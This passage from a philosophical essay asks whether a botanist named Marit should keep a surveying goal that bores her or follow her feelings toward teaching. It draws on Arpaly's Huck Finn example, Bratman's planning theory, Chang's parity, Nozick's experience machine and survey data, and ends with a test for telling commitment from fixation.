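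So Arpaly's challenge is mainly a problem for bored Marit, even though she satisfies Broome's requirement. If she is bored because of facts that count against surveying, such as the waste of her gift for explaining things, she might do better to quit against her own judgement.

Arpaly's best-known example is from Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is travelling on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is wrong because it deprives Jim's owner of her property. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim and meets two slave hunters, who ask whether the man on the raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell the truth but can't, and says, "He's white." Afterwards he despises himself for his weakness. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise because, after weeks of living with Jim, he has come to see Jim as a person, though he has never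 consciously drawn that conclusion.

At least on the wide-scope reading, Broome's requirement did not oblige Huck to betray Jim, because Huck could also have satisfied it by giving up his belief that he ought to betray him. Broome thinks that breaching a requirement of rationality always makes a person less than fully rational, even if he sees nothing wrong in the breach. But this is compatible with Arpaly's comparative claim. Huck was not fully rational when he lied to the slave hunters, but he might have been even less rational if he had ignored everything he had learned about Jim.

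*Coherence as competence* defends the requirement differently, arguing that incoherent people typically manifest dispositions that lead them badly wrong in other cases. Huck's later conduct fits this. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that after lying to protect Jim, Huck resolves to stop worrying about right and wrong and "always do whichever come handiest at the time". Near the end of the novel, slave hunters have recaptured Jim, and Huck could easily free him. Instead he joins Tom Sawyer in an elaborate escape game that lasts three weeks. They fill Jim's cabin with rats and snakes and hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food. Biting it badly damages Jim's teeth, but Huck is delighted with how well the trick worked.

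Clarke concludes that Huck never fully recognised Jim as a person, and that people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions. This weakens Huck as an example but not Emily, since Arpaly can stipulate that Emily's restlessness tracks good reasons. Marit can't stipulate this about her own boredom and has to find out what is causing it. Once she knows, she can take the cause into account in her judgement and no longer needs to act against that judgement.

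### What a divided life costs

Even if bored Marit is coherent and has judged correctly, her life may be worse for the conflict. Michael Stocker argued in 1976 that a good life requires some harmony between a person's motives and what she thinks justifies her actions. In his example, a friend visits you in hospital, and you are touched until you realise that he came only because he thought it was his duty. He had good reason to visit, but he did not come for your sake. Someone who always acts only from duty cannot have friendship or love.

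Motive matters less in surveying than in friendship. A list that Marit makes out of duty is as useful to an ecologist as one she makes with delight. Her pupils, though, would probably notice if she taught them only out of duty. The split Stocker describes may therefore be a stronger objection to teaching without enthusiasm than to surveying without it. The split would still deprive bored Marit of something, because she can no longer love her subject as she once did.

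Frankfurt's earlier work concerns which of a person's conflicting desires are really her own. He imagined a drug addict who craves the drug and hates the craving. The addict wants to act on his desire to quit, so he identifies with that desire, and the craving moves him against his will. Ullmann-Margalit proposed using such higher-order wishes to choose between present and future values, but Frankfurt uses them to explain when an action is a person's own. Bored Marit wants her commitment to the record to guide her and regards her longing for the classroom as a distraction, so by Frankfurt's standard her decision to stay is her own. Akratic Marit may be more like the addict, if she wishes she would act on her desire to teach.

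Identifying with a desire doesn't make it a good one to act on. *Values, Agency, and Welfare* (Raibley 2013) discusses a passage in which Christine Korsgaard notices that she wants a piece of cake, decides it isn't worth the calories, and walks away with a sense of dignity. Arpaly observed that a woman with severe anorexia could have exactly the same thoughts, and would feel in control of herself even though her illness was driving the decision. Reflecting on a desire is also a mental process, and it can go wrong as easily as the desire can.

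Raibley proposes that people fare well to the extent that they resemble a model of a well-functioning agent. Such an agent realises her values and is healthy enough to keep doing so. Her values fit together, and she revises them in response to evidence, including how she feels when she acts on them. Her values also conflict little with her drives and emotions.

Claudia, an attorney invented by the philosopher Daniel Haybron, falls short of this model. She prefers wealth and status to happiness and has plenty of both. Her work leaves her anxious, irritable and mildly depressed. She could be happy teaching or painting, but she has no regrets and made no factual mistake. Raibley thinks she is faring worse than she could, partly because she doesn't adjust her values when pursuing them keeps making her miserable. He also thinks the conflict is bad for her in itself, as well as through its effects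 on her health.

Raibley accepts that values are usually a good guide to what would benefit a person, because they reflect a lot of information and sustain long projects, but thinks they should give way when they clash with drives and emotional responses that can't easily change. This suggests that Marit should find out how easily her boredom can change. If surveying with volunteers would cure it, she could resolve the conflict without giving up her goal. If she has been just as bored through ten years of changing colleagues and habitats, Raibley's view supports changing the goal.

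His theory concerns what is good for Marit, though, and she may care more about other things. He allows that people can knowingly sacrifice their own welfare, and if the record is important enough, bored Marit may be right to do so. Yao also doubts that people need to be wholehearted to have an excellent character. A tendency to be bored can come with a quick and lively mind, as it does in Sherlock Holmes, so Marit's boredom might be inseparable from qualities that make her a good botanist.

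### Reasons to hold on

Broome thinks that rationality requires people not to drop an intention without reconsidering it. This protects Marit's goal a little, since she shouldn't leave the survey post without thinking again. But she can satisfy the requirement by reconsidering for an afternoon and then resigning.

Michael Bratman's theory of planning gives her a stronger reason to persist. People have limited time to deliberate, and they need to coordinate with others and with their own later actions. Plans help only if people don't keep reopening them. Suppose that surveying suits Marit well, but each day still has a 30% chance of being flat, regardless of the day before. If she resigned for good the first time she had two flat days in a row, she would have about an even chance of leaving within ten working days. She would do better to reconsider once a year, when she can look back on the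 whole season.

Bratman also suggested that someone tempted to abandon a plan should ask how she will feel at the end of it. If Marit expects to be glad she finished the flora of her district, and would regret stopping, she has some reason to continue through the dull stretches. But this gladness is weak evidence if she would be equally glad after a career in teaching, just as Deborah would be glad of whichever child she had.

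Bratman's theory supports bored Marit, who has a plan and no settled judgement against it. It gives akratic Marit much less support. She has already reconsidered her plan and judged against it, so she can't defend carrying on by saying that plans should be hard to reopen. She may still be very determined. Yao (2017) argues in *Strong-willed Akrasia* that people can be strong-willed in acting against their best judgement, so willpower alone doesn't show that someone is right to carry on.

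Ruth Chang gives commitment a larger role. She thinks two options can be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. If the two posts were exactly equal, a $10 pay rise for surveying would make it the better one. If Marit thinks such a small improvement wouldn't settle the matter, the posts may be on a par. Chang argues that Marit can then commit herself to being someone who records plants, and that this commitment gives her a new reason to survey. Such reasons count only when her other reasons have failed to settle the choice. Bored Marit might have committed herself in this way, but akratic Marit can't, because she has judged that her other reasons favour teaching.

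The way some people hold a goal makes a mismatch with their feelings almost predictable. Most large plans serve a person's needs, such as a need for status or company. On one account, a plan becomes a *life goal* when the person starts to care about success for its own sake. She protects the aim from change, pursues it outside any particular job, and looks for better ways of achieving it. She can then keep pursuing the aim even when it no longer serves the needs that first led her to it. For example, if Marit loved recording plants as a lonely student because it brought her friends, she might now keep recording them even though it harms her friendships.

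A goal of this kind can give a life direction and meaning, but it can also cause strain. It may even have begun as a way of coping. Someone with agoraphobia might organise her whole life around being happy close to home, and we would suspect that she chose this goal out of fear. Marit should be equally suspicious of her own goal if she took up fieldwork mainly to avoid speaking in front of people.

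### When the feeling is the faulty party

Depression shows that a person can be right to keep a goal that feels worthless. One of its two main symptoms is a loss of interest or pleasure in almost everything. A depressed father may feel nothing at his daughter's violin concert and still judge correctly that it is worth attending. If he stayed at home because the concert felt pointless, he would be trusting a feeling that the illness had produced. In a treatment called behavioural activation, patients schedule activities that matter to them and do them whatever their mood. For some patients, interest returns only after they start doing these activities.

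Depression affects what people believe as well as what they feel, so the same father might also conclude that his daughter would be better off without him. A depressed person therefore can't always rely on his judgement to correct his feelings. He may have to rely on conclusions he reached when he was well, or on people who know him.

Marit might suspect depression if teaching had become boring too, but her rating of 9 suggests that something about surveying in particular bores her.

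Addiction produces the opposite error. A gambler may find a slot machine completely absorbing while judging that it is ruining him, so his absorption is poor evidence that gambling deserves his time. He may still strongly want to play after he has stopped enjoying it, since people can want something without liking it.

These cases show that a conflict between a feeling and a goal isn't enough to tell us which one is wrong. The woman with anorexia should give up her goal and act on her hunger, whereas the depressed father should keep his goal.

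### Whether felt value is what matters

Even an accurate feeling might not be what makes a life worthwhile. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined an *experience machine* that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain would think she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse to connect, and he concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside, including whether they actually do the things they experience doing.

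Suppose the machine offered Marit a lifetime of apparent teaching, with a felt value of 10 and no real pupils. If she refuses, her 9 for teaching doesn't capture everything she values in it, and presumably she also wants someone to learn about plants. But she would probably refuse a lifetime of imaginary species too. Her refusals would show that felt value isn't all that matters to her, but not how much it matters when both jobs are real.

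Felipe De Brigard (2010) suspected that people refuse the machine partly because they prefer whatever life they already have. To test this, he asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they were already connected to it by mistake and could choose to stay or return to reality. Each student read one of three versions of the scenario.

| What the student learned about real life | Would stay connected |
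|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% |
| They are a prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| They are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Nearly everyone should have chosen to leave, even for prison, if contact with reality mattered more than anything else, and far more than half should have left for a life of luxury if only pleasant experience mattered. De Brigard took the results as evidence of a bias towards the status quo. The groups were small, so the difference between 46% and 50% is about one student. The survey also didn't offer a life of bliss, because the machine life was the one the students already knew.

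Later studies found that most people reject Nozick's original offer, but their answers depend heavily on the details. In a study by Dan Weijers (2014), 84% refused to connect. Many gave reasons they had been told to ignore, such as the risk that the machine would break down. When Weijers asked what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half their life in a machine, opinion was almost evenly divided. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% would connect to the machine but 53% would take a pill that gave them similar experiences, so the machine itself evidently puts some people off. They also found that 89% would take a pill that improved their general functioning.

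These studies record what people say they would choose, which doesn't settle what is valuable, but they give Marit a useful way to check her judgement. She has been surveying for years, so surveying is her status quo. She can ask whether she would leave teaching for a survey post that bored her if she already taught and loved it. If she wouldn't, habit may be keeping her in surveying more than her reasons are.

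### Commitment and fixation

Marit's persistence is a commitment if it depends on reasons she still accepts, so that she would reconsider if they failed, and a fixation if she would carry on regardless. How long she has worked and how much she has given up don't distinguish the two.

She can test herself before the next season by writing down what the record is for and what would lead her to stop, then giving the page to a colleague so that she can't quietly revise it. She might write that ecologists need the record to measure the decline of common plants. She would stop if no ecologist has used it within two years, or if she is still bored after a full season with volunteers and no longer thinks the record is worth the boredom.

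Two years later, no ecologist has used the record. If she quits the survey, or continues because of new evidence that would persuade someone with no stake in it, she was committed to the record's purpose. But she may instead say that a museum might want the record one day and, when the museum declines, that she has come too far to stop. Her stated reasons then change while her intention stays the same, which suggests that the intention never depended on them. By Coates's standard, she was not following her judgement even when it agreed with her intention.

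Akratic Marit has in effect already taken the test. She has concluded that her reasons favour teaching, but she is still in the field. She might have good reasons for staying that she hasn't yet put into words, as Emily had for leaving. But she could treat her persistence as a commitment only if she identified those reasons and they changed her judgement.

The test suits projects that people justify by their results, which is how bored Marit defends her survey. It doesn't suit every attachment. A loving parent might be unable to name anything that would make her give up on her child, and few people would call that a fixation.

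If Marit cared only about the species count, she would write down just one condition, that another job would let her record more species. She would not list her boredom or the ecologists' lack of interest. She could still have consistent preferences and intend exactly what she judged she ought to do.
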